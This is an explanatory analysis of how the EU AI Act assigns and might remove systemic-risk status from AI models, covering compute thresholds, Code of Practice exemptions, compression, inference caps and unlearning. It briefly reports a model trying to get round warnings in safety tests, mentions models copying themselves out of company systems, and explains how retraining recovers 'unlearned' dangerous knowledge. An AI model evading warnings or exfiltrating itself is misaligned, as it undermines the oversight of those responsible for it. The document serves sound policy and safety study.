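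Open-weight models have been catching up quickly. Edwards and Emberson of Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points on the index, since January. An earlier Epoch AI estimate was three months and about 7 points. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used a different index, from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, and found in June that the open-weight GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4, a closed model released 3.4 months earlier.

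The lag varies between skills, however. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that open-weight models were about seven months behind on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly. They could also lag in virology or hacking. An open-weight model with a higher overall score may still be worse at the task that makes the company's model dangerous, so the comparison has to cover each dangerous capability separately.

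Marginal risk is also less relevant to harms that come from a model's wide use. If millions of people rely on a model that discriminates against some of them, a better model that anyone can download does not help the people affected. The marginal-risk argument works for harms that depend on scarce knowledge or skill, such as harms from weapons or cyberattacks, because the attacker chooses which model to use.

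Several open-weight models that have overtaken Claude 3.7 Sonnet probably don't have systemic-risk status. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5, which scored 148.2, took 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and DeepSeek-V3.2, which scored 146.5, took 4.2 × 10^24. Both estimates are below the threshold, so the presumption does not apply. Anthropic could fairly complain that it has duties that the makers of better models don't.

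The Commission could designate the stronger models instead of removing the weaker one's status. This would treat the companies more equally and give the Commission some influence over later versions, but it would not recall the copies of open-weight models that people have already downloaded. Because those copies would remain available, the weaker model would still add little to the risk of weapons and cyberattacks, and the reason for supervising it would not return.

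### Moving the threshold for everyone

Lawmakers provided a way to keep the status up to date, but it applies to all models at once. Under Article 51(3), as reproduced by ai-act-law.eu, the Commission "shall" adopt delegated acts to amend the compute threshold and to supplement the benchmarks and indicators "when necessary, for these thresholds to reflect the state of the art". The Commission therefore has a duty to update the threshold, but it must judge when an update is necessary.

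Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies. He adds that experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who helped lead the drafting of the Code, also supported revising the threshold. The Commission planned to brief member states on the issue in September 2025.

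In February 2026 the Commission's priorities for the year included reviewing the threshold, but work on the criteria for systemic risk was a low priority, according to an internal note summarised in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Two months later, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) that the Commission still had not committed to an update. He described the threshold as reflecting the technology of 2023. There is no public sign that the Commission had changed it by late October 2026.

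Nobody has a reliable count of the models above 10^25 FLOP, because many companies don't publish their training compute. The website Tech Jack Solutions put the number in Epoch's database at 12 in April 2026. A month later, the site's *Epoch AI May 7 Data* (2026) cited a second-hand report of more than 30. The two figures are hard to reconcile, and both may include models that don't have the status because they aren't on the EU market. But Bertuzzi expected tens of models to cross the threshold within months, so the group is growing.

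If the Commission raised the threshold to 10^26 FLOP, the effect on five models would be as follows. The compute estimates come from Epoch AI, which labels those for GPT-5 and Grok 4 as speculative.

| Model | Release | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Index score | Above 10^25? | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 126.0 | Yes | No |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 142.0 | Yes | No |
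| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 147.4 | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150.0 | Yes | No |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148.2 | No | No |

The higher threshold would remove the status from GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which newer models have overtaken. But it would also remove it from GPT-5, the most capable of the five, while Grok 4, which scored lower, would keep it. Developers can now get more capability from each unit of compute, so a higher threshold cannot reliably separate old models from new ones. It would also exempt future models that reach the frontier with less than 10^26 FLOP, unless the Commission designated them.

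A higher threshold might not settle whether models that already have the status keep it. It would remove the presumption for the company's model, but under Article 51(1) any model that actually has high-impact capabilities would still have the status. The company would have a good argument that its model lacks those capabilities, because it is 25 points behind the leader. A well-drafted delegated act would state what happens to models that already have the status, and from what date. It could not end designations under Article 52(4), which rest on separate decisions.

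The Commission could instead use the same power to add a benchmark that compares models with the current leaders. For example, it could presume high-impact capabilities only if a model exceeded the compute threshold and also scored within 15 points of the best model. An overtaken model would then have a clear way to lose the status. It is uncertain whether the power to "supplement" benchmarks allows the Commission to narrow the presumption like this. A general benchmark would also miss an old model with one dangerous skill.

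### Lighter duties without losing the status

A provider may escape some burdens even if its model keeps the status. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, reduces several duties for models that other models have overtaken or that closely resemble a safe one. The Code matters more because providers have no technical standards to follow instead. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated on 21 October 2026, notes that the Commission had not yet requested any for general-purpose models.

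The Code's basic safety test is based on a model's own capabilities, not its rank among other models. Under Measure 4.1, a signatory defines capability tiers for each serious risk, identifies the tier the model has reached, and then decides whether the risk is acceptable. A model that reaches the tier for helping amateurs make biological weapons stays in that tier even if every rival overtakes it. The market can still affect the assessment, because signatories also study the capabilities of other models and the balance between attack and defence. But no rule in the Code makes a risk acceptable just because a newer model poses a greater one.

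#### Models similar to a safe one

The first reduction applies to "similarly safe or safer" models. The signatory compares its model with a reference model, one risk at a time. The reference model must have been on the market before the Code's publication in July 2025 or have passed a full risk assessment, and there must be no other good reason to think its risks are unacceptable. The signatory also needs detailed knowledge of the reference model. Under the Code, a signatory is assumed to have this knowledge of its own models, but for another company's model it would need the parameters and everything else required for a full assessment.

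Appendix 2.2 sets three tests:

- The signatory foresees no materially different way in which the model could cause the harm.
- The model scores no higher than the reference model on all relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from negligible error or minor gains that do not materially increase the risk.
- No known difference between the models, for example in architecture, tools or safeguards, is likely to increase the risk materially.

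The signatory must leave a safety margin for uncertainty in the benchmarks and in its knowledge of the reference model. If the model passes, the signatory does not have to arrange independent external evaluations for that risk or give outside evaluators free access to study the model after release. The signatory also does not have to publish a summary of its report on the model. It must still assess the risks, maintain safeguards and report serious incidents.

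These tests are stricter than the marginal-risk argument. The company could not meet them by showing that a rival's closed model is more dangerous, because they require a *safe* reference model that the company has detailed information about. It might have more success comparing its compressed version with the original, which it released before July 2025. Compression would probably lower the benchmark scores, but the compressed version would fail the third test if its safeguards had also been weakened.

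The reduction is reversible. If the reference model later turns out not to be safe enough, the signatory has six months to find another or meet the full duties.

#### Fewer reports on older models

The second reduction applies to the reports that signatories send to the AI Office. Measure 7.6 requires an updated report at least every six months, but only for a model that is among the signatory's own most capable models on the market. A large developer that releases a better model can therefore stop the regular updates for the older one. The company in the example has only one model, so that model remains its most capable one however many rival models have overtaken it.

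The company could still skip the regular updates if the model's capabilities, tendencies and access to tools had not changed since the last report. But it would have to send an update whenever it had reason to think its case for the model's safety no longer held, for example after a serious incident or an increase in inference compute. It might also have to send one when testing methods improve, which matters for old models because researchers may find abilities the original tests missed.

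#### Less security for models behind a downloadable one

The third reduction is the clearest example of relative treatment. Commitment 6 of the Code requires signatories to protect their models from theft and unauthorised access, but exempts a model whose capabilities are "inferior" to those of at least one model that anyone can download, since a thief would gain little by stealing the weaker model.

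Epoch's estimates suggest how soon the exemption could apply. If open-weight models stay 8 points behind the leader and take four months to gain 8 points, they gain 2 points a month on any model that doesn't improve. They would pass today's best model after about four months, and a model released 4 points behind the leader after two months.

However, four months may be too short. Epoch AI compares the 8-point gap to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. GPT-5 came out on 7 August 2025 with a score of 150.0, and the open-weight Kimi K2.6 passed it about eight and a half months later, on 20 April 2026, with 151.6. The table gives both rates.

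| Points behind the best model on release | Time to exemption if 8 points take 4 months | Time to exemption if 8 points take 8.5 months |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 months | 8.5 months |
| 4 | 2 months | 4.25 months |
| 8 or more | Immediate | Immediate |

The company in the example would probably have qualified long ago if the overall score were decisive. Claude 3.7 Sonnet led open-weight models for about three months, until an updated version of DeepSeek-R1 scored 142.2 in May 2025. That 0.2-point lead is too small to be conclusive, but a version of Alibaba's Qwen3 reached 145.8 two months later. At the faster rate, a designated model could qualify for the security exemption before its provider could request reassessment, which is allowed only after six months.

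The Code's wording may delay or prevent the exemption. Its glossary defines "model" as a general-purpose AI model *with systemic risk*, and uses "AI model" to include others. On a literal reading, the exemption applies only if the downloadable model also has the status. Epoch estimates that the DeepSeek and Qwen3 models each took less than 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train, so neither would count without a designation. The AI Office might reject this reading, because a model's legal status makes no difference to a thief, and Samwald and colleagues ask readers to interpret the Code in light of its purpose. But if the literal reading is correct, the Commission could release closed models from the security commitment by designating an open-weight one.

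The meaning of "inferior" is also unclear. Under the Code, signatories should compare single versions of models, but this exemption has no benchmarks or safety margin, unlike the exemption for similarly safe models. A provider could rely on an overall score, while the AI Office could insist that the downloadable model be better at every dangerous task. The second approach fits the exemption's purpose, since a thief might want a model for one exceptional skill.

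Defenders of the exemption can argue that it saves money without giving attackers anything new. Signatories would otherwise have to encrypt the parameters, check the backgrounds of staff and protect the model against professional hackers with a budget of up to €1 million. They could spend the savings on securing newer models, which are more worth stealing. The exemption is also unlikely to prove a mistake later, because a downloadable model stays available for good.

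Critics can reply that the Code's security measures protect against sabotage, such as tampering with the training data, and against a model copying itself out of the company's systems, as well as against theft. If an attacker secretly alters an older model that thousands of businesses use, a better model being available for download does not protect those businesses. The exemption would be easier to defend if it ended only the measures against theft and kept those against tampering as long as the model had users.

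A provider that qualifies for the exemption may still need to secure its model. The Code does not amend the AI Act, and following it is not conclusive proof of compliance. Article 55 still requires an adequate level of protection for every model with the status. The exemption is best understood as a judgment about what protection is adequate once a better model is free to download, and the AI Office could decide differently about a model that is still widely used.

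## Does less computing power mean less risk?

The company in the example has another argument, which does not depend on its rivals. It has compressed its model to run on cheaper hardware, and it may argue that a model that needs less computing power poses less risk. "Less computing power" can mean any of these:

- less training compute, so the developer used fewer operations to make the model;
- a smaller model, with fewer parameters or with parameters that take up less memory;
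- less inference compute, so the model does fewer calculations each time it answers or acts.

The company's compressed model takes up less memory and probably needs less inference compute. Its training compute has not fallen, because that figure counts all the computation already used to train it.

A smaller model may have taken more compute to train than a larger one. For some language models, the European Commission accepts 6 × parameters × tokens as an estimate of training compute, where tokens are the word fragments from which the model learns. By this estimate, training a model with 100 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the threshold for the presumption. Training a model four times as large on 4 trillion tokens takes 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP, which is just below it.

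### How much ability does compression remove?

Quantisation stores each parameter less precisely. A model with 400 billion parameters takes up about 800 gigabytes at the usual 16 bits per parameter, and 200 gigabytes at 4 bits. It still has 400 billion parameters, so quantisation does not change its size under Annex XIII.

Compressing a model usually reduces its ability only slightly. Kurtic, Marques and colleagues (2025), in *"Give Me BF16 or Give Me Death"?*, tested compressed versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. One 8-bit format lost essentially no accuracy and another lost 1–3%. Versions with parameters stored at 4 bits performed about as well as the 8-bit versions.

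Pruning removes the parameters that contribute least, one by one or in whole layers. In *SparseGPT* (2023), Frantar and Alistarh removed half the parameters of a 175-billion-parameter model with very little loss in its ability to predict text. That is a crude measure, because a pruned model could still predict text well after losing a skill that the test passages rarely require.

Distillation trains a smaller "student" model to imitate a larger "parent". DeepSeek used its R1 reasoning model to help produce about 800,000 examples, then trained much smaller models of several sizes on them. Its paper on R1 (2025) gives the results.

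| Model | Parameters | Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | Programming (LiveCodeBench) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (parent) | 671 billion | 79.8% | 71.5% | 65.9% |
| Student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 62.1% | 57.2% |
| Student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 59.1% | 53.1% |
| Student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 49.1% | 37.6% |
| Student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 33.8% | 16.9% |

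The largest student in the table scored about 90% as high as R1 with a twentieth of the parameters. The smallest lost most of R1's ability, and its science score is not far above the 25% expected from guessing. But the 32-billion-parameter student needs almost as much compute per token as R1, which uses only 37 billion of its parameters for each token. Making a model much smaller can therefore reduce inference compute only slightly.

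These results don't help the company much, because if it only quantised its model, the model has probably kept nearly all its abilities. Shrinking a model far enough will remove abilities, but the provider has to prove the loss by testing each dangerous skill, because file size and parameter count don't measure it.

Small models also keep improving. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* predicts that any ability that appears in the leading models will probably be widely available in less than a year, and cites open models that run on a personal computer. A provider can't see how people use a model on their own computers, so a model's small size can make misuse harder to detect.

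### Counting compute after a model changes

Suppose a provider's model has 400 billion parameters and took 4.0 × 10^25 FLOP to train. If the provider quantises the model, the total stays the same unless the provider retrains it afterwards, because converting the parameters to lower precision involves no training. The European Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its numerical precision, so low-precision training counts in full.

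Next, the provider distils the model into a student with 100 billion parameters. The parent writes 10 trillion tokens of practice text. The provider discards half of it, trains the student from scratch on the rest and publishes none of it. The student's total has these parts:

- Training the student takes 6 × 10^11 × 5 × 10^12 = 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP.
- Writing the practice text takes about two operations per parameter for each token, or 2 × 4 × 10^11 × 10^13 = 8.0 × 10^24 FLOP.
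- Training the parent adds nothing, because the annex to the Guidelines lets the provider leave it out.

The student's total is 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, so the presumption applies. It would not apply without the discarded text, because the total would then be 7.0 × 10^24 FLOP.

The provider could have reached a much lower total for a similar student by publishing the synthetic data. The Commission doesn't require providers to count the compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data, because it may be impossible to tell such data from other public text. If the provider published all 10 trillion tokens, the student's total would fall to 3.0 × 10^24. Excluding this compute makes sense for a company that collects the text from the internet without knowing its origin, but less sense for the company that generated it.

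The student's compute total would rise if the provider pruned the parent and used the remaining parameters as the student's starting point. When a developer builds a model from existing parameters, the Commission counts the compute used to train them. The annex's exclusion for parent models in distillation would probably not apply, because the student would contain part of the parent.

| What the provider does | Counted training compute (FLOP) | Above 10^25? |
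|---|---|---|
| Trains the original model | 4.0 × 10^25 | Yes |
| Quantises it without retraining | 4.0 × 10^25 | Yes |
| Distils a new student with private synthetic text | 1.1 × 10^25 | Yes |
| Distils the same student but publishes all the text | 3.0 × 10^24 | No |
| Distils with private text, starting from the pruned parent | 5.1 × 10^25 | Yes |

The student model may still have systemic-risk status even if its total is 3.0 × 10^24. As the first section explained, the Commission could rely on paragraph 23 of the Guidelines to treat the student as part of its parent model's lifecycle.

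#### When another company modifies the model

Another company fine-tunes the student model with 2.0 × 10^24 FLOP. Under the one-third rule, the company becomes the provider of the modified model if it uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the company can neither find out nor estimate the original model's training compute, the European Commission sets the threshold at a third of 10^25 FLOP if the original has systemic-risk status and a third of 10^23 FLOP if it doesn't.

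The Commission also measures "training compute" in two ways. For models with systemic-risk status, it uses the cumulative total, including compute for synthetic data. For other models, it counts only the operations that directly update the parameters. The same fine-tuning can therefore be above or below the threshold, depending on which measure applies.

| Position of the student | Training compute (FLOP) | One third | Is the second company a provider? |
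|---|---|---|---|
| Separate model with the status | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^24 | No |
| Separate model without the status | 3.0 × 10^24 | 1.0 × 10^24 | Yes |
| Same model as its parent | At least 4.0 × 10^25 | At least 1.3 × 10^25 | No |
| Has the status, compute unknown | – | 3.3 × 10^24 | No |
| Lacks the status, compute unknown | – | 3.3 × 10^22 | Yes |

The second company becomes a provider only when the student model lacks systemic-risk status, which seems backwards. Its duties are then light because they cover only the modification, such as documenting the new training data. The Commission chose a relative threshold because the same change takes more compute on a larger model.

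The consequences are heavier if a company exceeds the one-third threshold when modifying a model that has systemic-risk status. The modified model is then also presumed to have high-impact capabilities, even if the company made it weaker. The company must notify the Commission and take on the extra duties. In its notification, it could argue that its version falls short of today's most advanced models, an opportunity the original provider may no longer have.

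The one-third rule is only an indicator. A modifier could remove a model's safeguards using far less than a third of the original training compute. The Commission could still treat such a change as significant, but the change wouldn't meet the indicator.

### Is training compute a good proxy for risk?

The case for using training compute to estimate risk rests on scaling laws, the observed pattern that models make fewer prediction errors when trained with more compute. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) argues that models with fewer errors tend to be more capable, and that more capable models can do more harm because criminals can misuse them and more people rely on them. The paper accepts that compute is an imperfect proxy, since some high-compute models may pose little risk and some low-compute models may pose a great deal.

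#### Better results from less compute

OpenAI's GPT-5 is a well-known exception to the pattern. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5 probably took less compute to train than its predecessor but did better on many useful tasks, such as coding and search. OpenAI had concentrated on post-training, the later stage in which a model can practise reasoning through problems. Epoch AI gives the example of a model that costs $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train. With the new methods, a developer could get the same performance by spending $20 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training. Epoch AI treats the tenfold saving as a rough figure that varies between benchmarks.

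GPT-4.5 had already shown that a bigger training run does not guarantee a better model. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, believes that OpenAI found it worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*

The GPT-5 case shows that compute is a poor way to rank models, but it doesn't show that the threshold missed a dangerous one, because Epoch AI's speculative estimate for GPT-5 is well above 10^25 FLOP. DeepSeek's updated R1 of May 2025 is stronger evidence against the threshold. The forum discussion *How to update if pre-training is dead* puts its pre-training at about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. R1 scored about the same on Epoch's index as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which took about eleven times as much compute. On those estimates, the presumption covers Claude 3.7 Sonnet but not R1, despite their similar scores.

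Part of the reason is that the count leaves out most research. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, even though the final training run shrank. A developer can therefore spend billions learning how to train a capable model with less compute, while the count includes only the final, smaller run.

#### Cheaper models with similar abilities

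In autumn 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol* describes the model as nearly matching the company's flagship, GPT-6 Astra, at one-fifth of the price per token. The price is weak evidence about inference compute, because it also depends on OpenAI's profit margin, and it is no evidence about training compute. It does show how cheaply a customer can buy nearly the same ability.

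The gap between Sol and Astra depends on the task. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI's new GPT-6.1 Sol gets surprisingly close to Astra*, Sol equalled Astra on the software engineering test DeepSWE and came within 2.1 percentage points of it on a test of operating a computer. Astra kept its lead in scientific work, where it cost $23.80 per task, compared with $5.47 for Sol.

Sol also behaved worse than Astra in OpenAI's safety tests. It failed 4.3% of the computer-use stress tests, compared with 2.4% for Astra, and tried to get round warnings in 23.5% of cases, compared with 17.4%. A provider that replaces an expensive model with a cheap one may therefore lose some reliability as well as a little ability.

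GPT-6.1 Terra is stronger evidence against treating low cost as low risk. Its price per token is half of Sol's and a tenth of Astra's, yet OpenAI rates it "Critical" for cybersecurity, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026). A model meets OpenAI's threshold for that rating if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and build working attacks on them without human help. OpenAI assigned the rating itself, and it still recommends Sol or Astra for the hardest coding tasks. But a developer has little reason to exaggerate the danger of a product it sells to the public.

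OpenAI also assesses its cheaper models alongside the expensive ones. It published Terra's safety report as the *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), and its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers the next versions of Astra and Sol together.

#### A specialised model below the threshold

ESM3 is a family of models that design proteins. A user supplies part of a protein's sequence, structure or function, and the model fills in the rest. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) argues that ESM3's providers should have the extra duties that come with systemic-risk status, even though it puts the model's training compute at 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP, about a tenth of the threshold. The paper divides a biological attack into seven steps and judges that ESM3 could make four of them easier: designing the agent, learning from tests,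 building the agent and turning it into a weapon. Anyone can download the smallest version, while the larger ones run behind an interface with safety filters.

The evidence for the danger is thin. Qureshi and colleagues based their ratings on the model's documentation rather than experiments, and they acknowledge that other researchers expect today's biological tools to add little to real-world risk. Their compute figure also looks wrong for the downloadable version, which has 1.4 billion parameters. Using the 771 billion training tokens they cite, the Commission's formula gives about 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP. That is below even the 10^23 FLOP in the rule of thumb for general-purpose models, unless training repeated the data more than fifteen times. The published figure more plausibly belongs to the largest version, with 98 billion parameters.

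That correction weakens the legal argument. But if the small version does help attackers, the correction also makes compute look like an even worse proxy for this kind of risk.

Qureshi and colleagues accept that ESM3 appears to fall outside the rules at present. Only a general-purpose model can have systemic-risk status, and ESM3 does not fit the Commission's rule of thumb for such models because it does not use human language. However, Annex XIII gives biological sequences as an example of a model's inputs and outputs, which suggests that lawmakers had models like ESM3 in mind. The Commission also allows exceptions for models that miss the rule of thumb but still perform a wide range of tasks. To apply this exception to ESM3, it would have to decide that many tasks within protein science count as a wide range.

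Qureshi and colleagues propose that the Commission designate ESM3 on that basis and revise the Guidelines to match. They also suggest amending the Act so that models that are not general-purpose can have the status. Until one of these happens, the main obstacle is the general-purpose requirement rather than ESM3's low compute, because the Commission can designate a general-purpose model below the compute threshold.

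#### A first filter

The best argument for compute, which none of these cases refutes, is that a provider can estimate it before training begins, when there is no model to test and no users to count. The calculation is inexpensive, and an outsider such as a cloud company can check it without learning trade secrets. Heim and Koessler therefore recommend using compute as an initial filter to identify models for closer study, and capability evaluations to help decide what precautions each one needs. They would let regulators require precautions based on compute alone, provided that regulators can lift any that prove unnecessary.

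Their advice to count only pre-training is now outdated. It rested partly on the fact that fine-tuning usually added about 1% to the total. Epoch AI reports that developers have since expanded post-training, by a factor of ten every four months on one estimate, though it did not expect that pace to last much beyond a year. The Act's cumulative total includes post-training, so it is the better measure for newer models.

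The timing argument supports compute as a reason to give a model systemic-risk status, but not as the only reason for the model to keep it. Once a model exists, testers can examine it directly. A provider whose large training run produced a weak model should be able to use test results to show that it is weak. Likewise, low training compute shouldn't exempt the provider of a capable model from the duties.

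### Does a cap on inference compute lower the risk?

The company could also promise to limit how much its model computes before it answers, which can make the model less capable. In OpenAI's test with prompts designed to cause mistakes, GPT-6.1 Terra made errors in 16.7% of cases at low reasoning effort and 4.3% at maximum effort, according to Help Net Security. The test measures factual and similar errors rather than dangerous skills, but a higher error rate would also hinder an attacker who needs a long chain of correct steps.

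The effect of limiting computing power may not last when the provider updates the model. The previous Terra model, GPT-5.6 Terra, made errors in about 22% of cases at maximum effort, more than the new Terra made with little reasoning. Newer models can also need fewer tokens. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra used a third as many tokens per coding task as GPT-5.6 Sol and scored 7 points higher. A token cap that stopped GPT-5.6 Sol halfway through a task could let GPT-6 Astra finish with tokens left over.

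A user may also get around a cap on each answer by asking many times. If a capped model finds a working software exploit in 5% of attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 50 attempts is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%. Repeated attempts are useful for hacking because the attacker can see immediately whether an exploit works, but they are less useful for making a biological weapon because checking each attempt takes a laboratory.

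When inference is cheaper, an attacker with a fixed budget can make more attempts. At OpenAI's standard prices, $1,000 buys 20 million output tokens from Astra and 200 million from Terra. If a provider reduces the compute behind each answer and passes on the saving, the total risk can increase even if each answer becomes slightly less useful to the attacker.

A limit on each customer's total use would be harder to evade, provided the company checks identities to stop people from opening dozens of accounts. The limit would work only while the model stays on the company's servers, since a thief who copied the parameters could ignore it. The company could also lift it in minutes, perhaps because a large customer asked for more capacity. A cap on inference compute would not work for an open-weight model, because each user decides how long to run it.

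## Can dangerous capabilities be removed from a model?

A cap on inference compute leaves a model's knowledge and skills in its parameters. The company in the example could also try to remove a dangerous capability from the model, then argue that the model has become less capable. Several techniques are meant to do this, but most of them only make the capability harder to access.

### Refused, suppressed or absent

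Suppose a user asks the company's model how to make a virus spread more easily and gets no useful answer. The capability may be *refused*, meaning that the model still has the knowledge but the developer has trained it to decline such requests, usually by rewarding it for declining. It may be *suppressed*, meaning that the model gives wrong or meaningless answers but its parameters still hold the information, and a little further training brings it back. Or it may be *absent*, because the model never learned the subject or no longer holds the information, so anyone who wants the capability must teach it from the beginning.

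A model's capability has clearly fallen only if the capability is absent from the model. A refusal is a safeguard, and the European Commission does not accept safeguards as grounds for removing the status. Providers and regulators are most likely to disagree about suppression, because it lowers the model's test scores.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define removal precisely. Take a question whose answer nobody could work out from other facts, such as whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. Let Y be the correct answer, θ the model's parameters after training, and U(θ) the parameters after the developer has applied a removal technique. The technique has removed the answer completely if

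I(U(θ); Y) = 0,

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. In other words, if the organisation had dated from 1949 instead, the altered parameters would be no different, apart from the randomness of training. This is impractical to calculate for a large model, so researchers estimate it by training the model further and measuring how much returns.

Ordinary tests of a model's answers cannot establish whether a capability has been removed. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained one small model on English and Korean, and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only one until the two gave practically identical outputs in both languages. When they later taught both models Korean, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster because traces of the language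 remained in its parameters.

### Unlearning

Unlearning is further training that aims to make a model lose chosen knowledge and keep the rest. Much of the research uses a benchmark that Li, Pan and colleagues published in *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024). It originally had 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, hacking and chemistry, but later researchers use a version with about 3,670, going by the counts in *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026). The questions cover knowledge close to what an attacker would need rather than the most dangerous facts, because publishing those would help attackers. A low score suggests that a model lacks knowledge an attacker needs. A high score does not prove that the model is dangerous, since building a weapon also takes reasoning and planning.

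Li and colleagues also proposed an unlearning method, CUT, which later papers use in a revised form called RMU. It works on activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. On text about dangerous subjects, CUT pushes the activations towards those the model has when a prompt describes it as a novice. On general text, it keeps them close to their original values. Training minimises the sum

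L = L_forget + α · L_retain,

where L_forget measures how far the model is from novice-like activations on dangerous text, L_retain measures how much its activations have changed on general text, and α sets the weight given to general ability. The table gives the results for two models, with 7 and 34 billion parameters. Guessing would score 25%.

| Test | Zephyr-7B before | Zephyr-7B after | Yi-34B before | Yi-34B after |
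|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous biology | 65.5% | 29.3% | 76.3% | 30.9% |
| Hacking | 42.9% | 24.9% | 45.8% | 29.2% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 58.5% | 57.0% | 72.9% | 69.0% |

Zephyr-7B lost little general knowledge, but it lost much more in two neighbouring subjects, introductory virology and computer security, which students and defenders need. Li and colleagues did not try to unlearn chemistry because they were unsure the benefit would outweigh the damage to general ability. They believed the biology and hacking knowledge was gone, partly because simple classifiers trained on the model's activations could barely beat guessing.

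Deeb and Roger tested that belief with a stricter method. They made a model unlearn a set of unrelated facts, retrained it on four-fifths of them and tested it on the rest. Because the facts were unrelated, the retraining could not teach the model the test answers, so any it recovered must have remained in its parameters. As a check, they used the same procedure on a model that had never seen a list of invented birthdays, retraining it on some and testing it on the others. It scored at most 31.2%, not far above guessing.

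For knowledge from pre-training, models recovered at least 88% of their original accuracy after every unlearning method tested, including RMU, as long as the unlearning had done little damage to other abilities. That percentage is the recovered score divided by the original score, and both include lucky guesses. A model that originally got 70% right would return to at least about 62%. With no information left, it would still score 25% by guessing, which is 36% of its original score.

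Stronger unlearning can ruin a model without removing the targeted information. Deeb and Roger increased the strength of RMU on a set of historical dates until the model scored only 25% on the knowledge it was supposed to keep, but its accuracy on the dates was still high after retraining. Their retraining test works for separate facts but not for skills such as coding, and a model that passes could still hold information that this kind of retraining does not bring out.

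Later research has mostly confirmed the result. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) reports the conclusion that unlearning is about as robust as ordinary safety training, because both mainly obscure knowledge. According to *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026), some methods also make a model produce nonsense on the chosen subject instead of cleanly removing its knowledge. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) reports that harmless training on an unrelated task can undo unlearning. An insurer that fine-tunes a provider's model on claims forms could therefore restore some of the virology knowledge unintentionally.

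The newest results show some progress. In *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026), a standard unlearning method reduced Zephyr-7B's accuracy on dangerous biology to 26%. Retraining on 60 examples of the removed material raised it to 63%, close to the 65.5% that Li and colleagues measured before any unlearning. With an added step that hardens the model against retraining, accuracy was 36% after retraining on the same 60 examples. This is a large improvement, but retraining on so few examples is a light test of the method.

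The provider of a closed model can still make a reasonable case for unlearning. Outsiders can't retrain the model without its parameters unless the provider offers retraining as a service, and Deeb and Roger accept that making information hard enough to reach may be sufficient for safety. But this case depends on keeping the parameters secure, and the provider's duty to secure them would end if the model lost its systemic-risk status. If the provider then relaxed its security, someone could steal the parameters and recover most of what unlearning had hidden.

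### Filtering the training data

A developer can instead keep dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it. To test this, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. They trained one on all the data. For another, they discarded any document that contained at least two terms from a list of about 6,200 associated with dangerous biology, which removed about 8% of the documents in the main training stage. For a third, they used a classifier to check the flagged documents in the final training stage and restored those it classified as harmless.

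The last column of the table leaves out 405 questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, without seeing the question.

| Training data | Score on all biology questions | Score without the guessable questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8% | 43.2% |
| Filtered by word list | 39.9% | 34.7% |
| Filtered by word list, with classifier in the final stage | 41.2% | 33.9% |

Always choosing the longest answer would score 46% on this multiple-choice test, so a model trained without material on the subject could score 40% without knowing it. When O'Brien and colleagues had the models rate each answer separately instead of showing them all the choices together, the filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering did not measurably reduce their abilities in other subjects.

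O'Brien and colleagues also trained the filtered models on up to 300 million tokens about the missing subject. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much of this training as models with existing safeguards added after pre-training. Training on unrelated text did not restore the missing knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 300 million tokens is not very many, and suggest that an attacker's main difficulty may be finding good training material, because the computing cost is modest.

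In the study, filtering added at most 0.83% to the training compute, which would have been about 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP for the company's model. But the company would have had to filter before training, so it's too late now.

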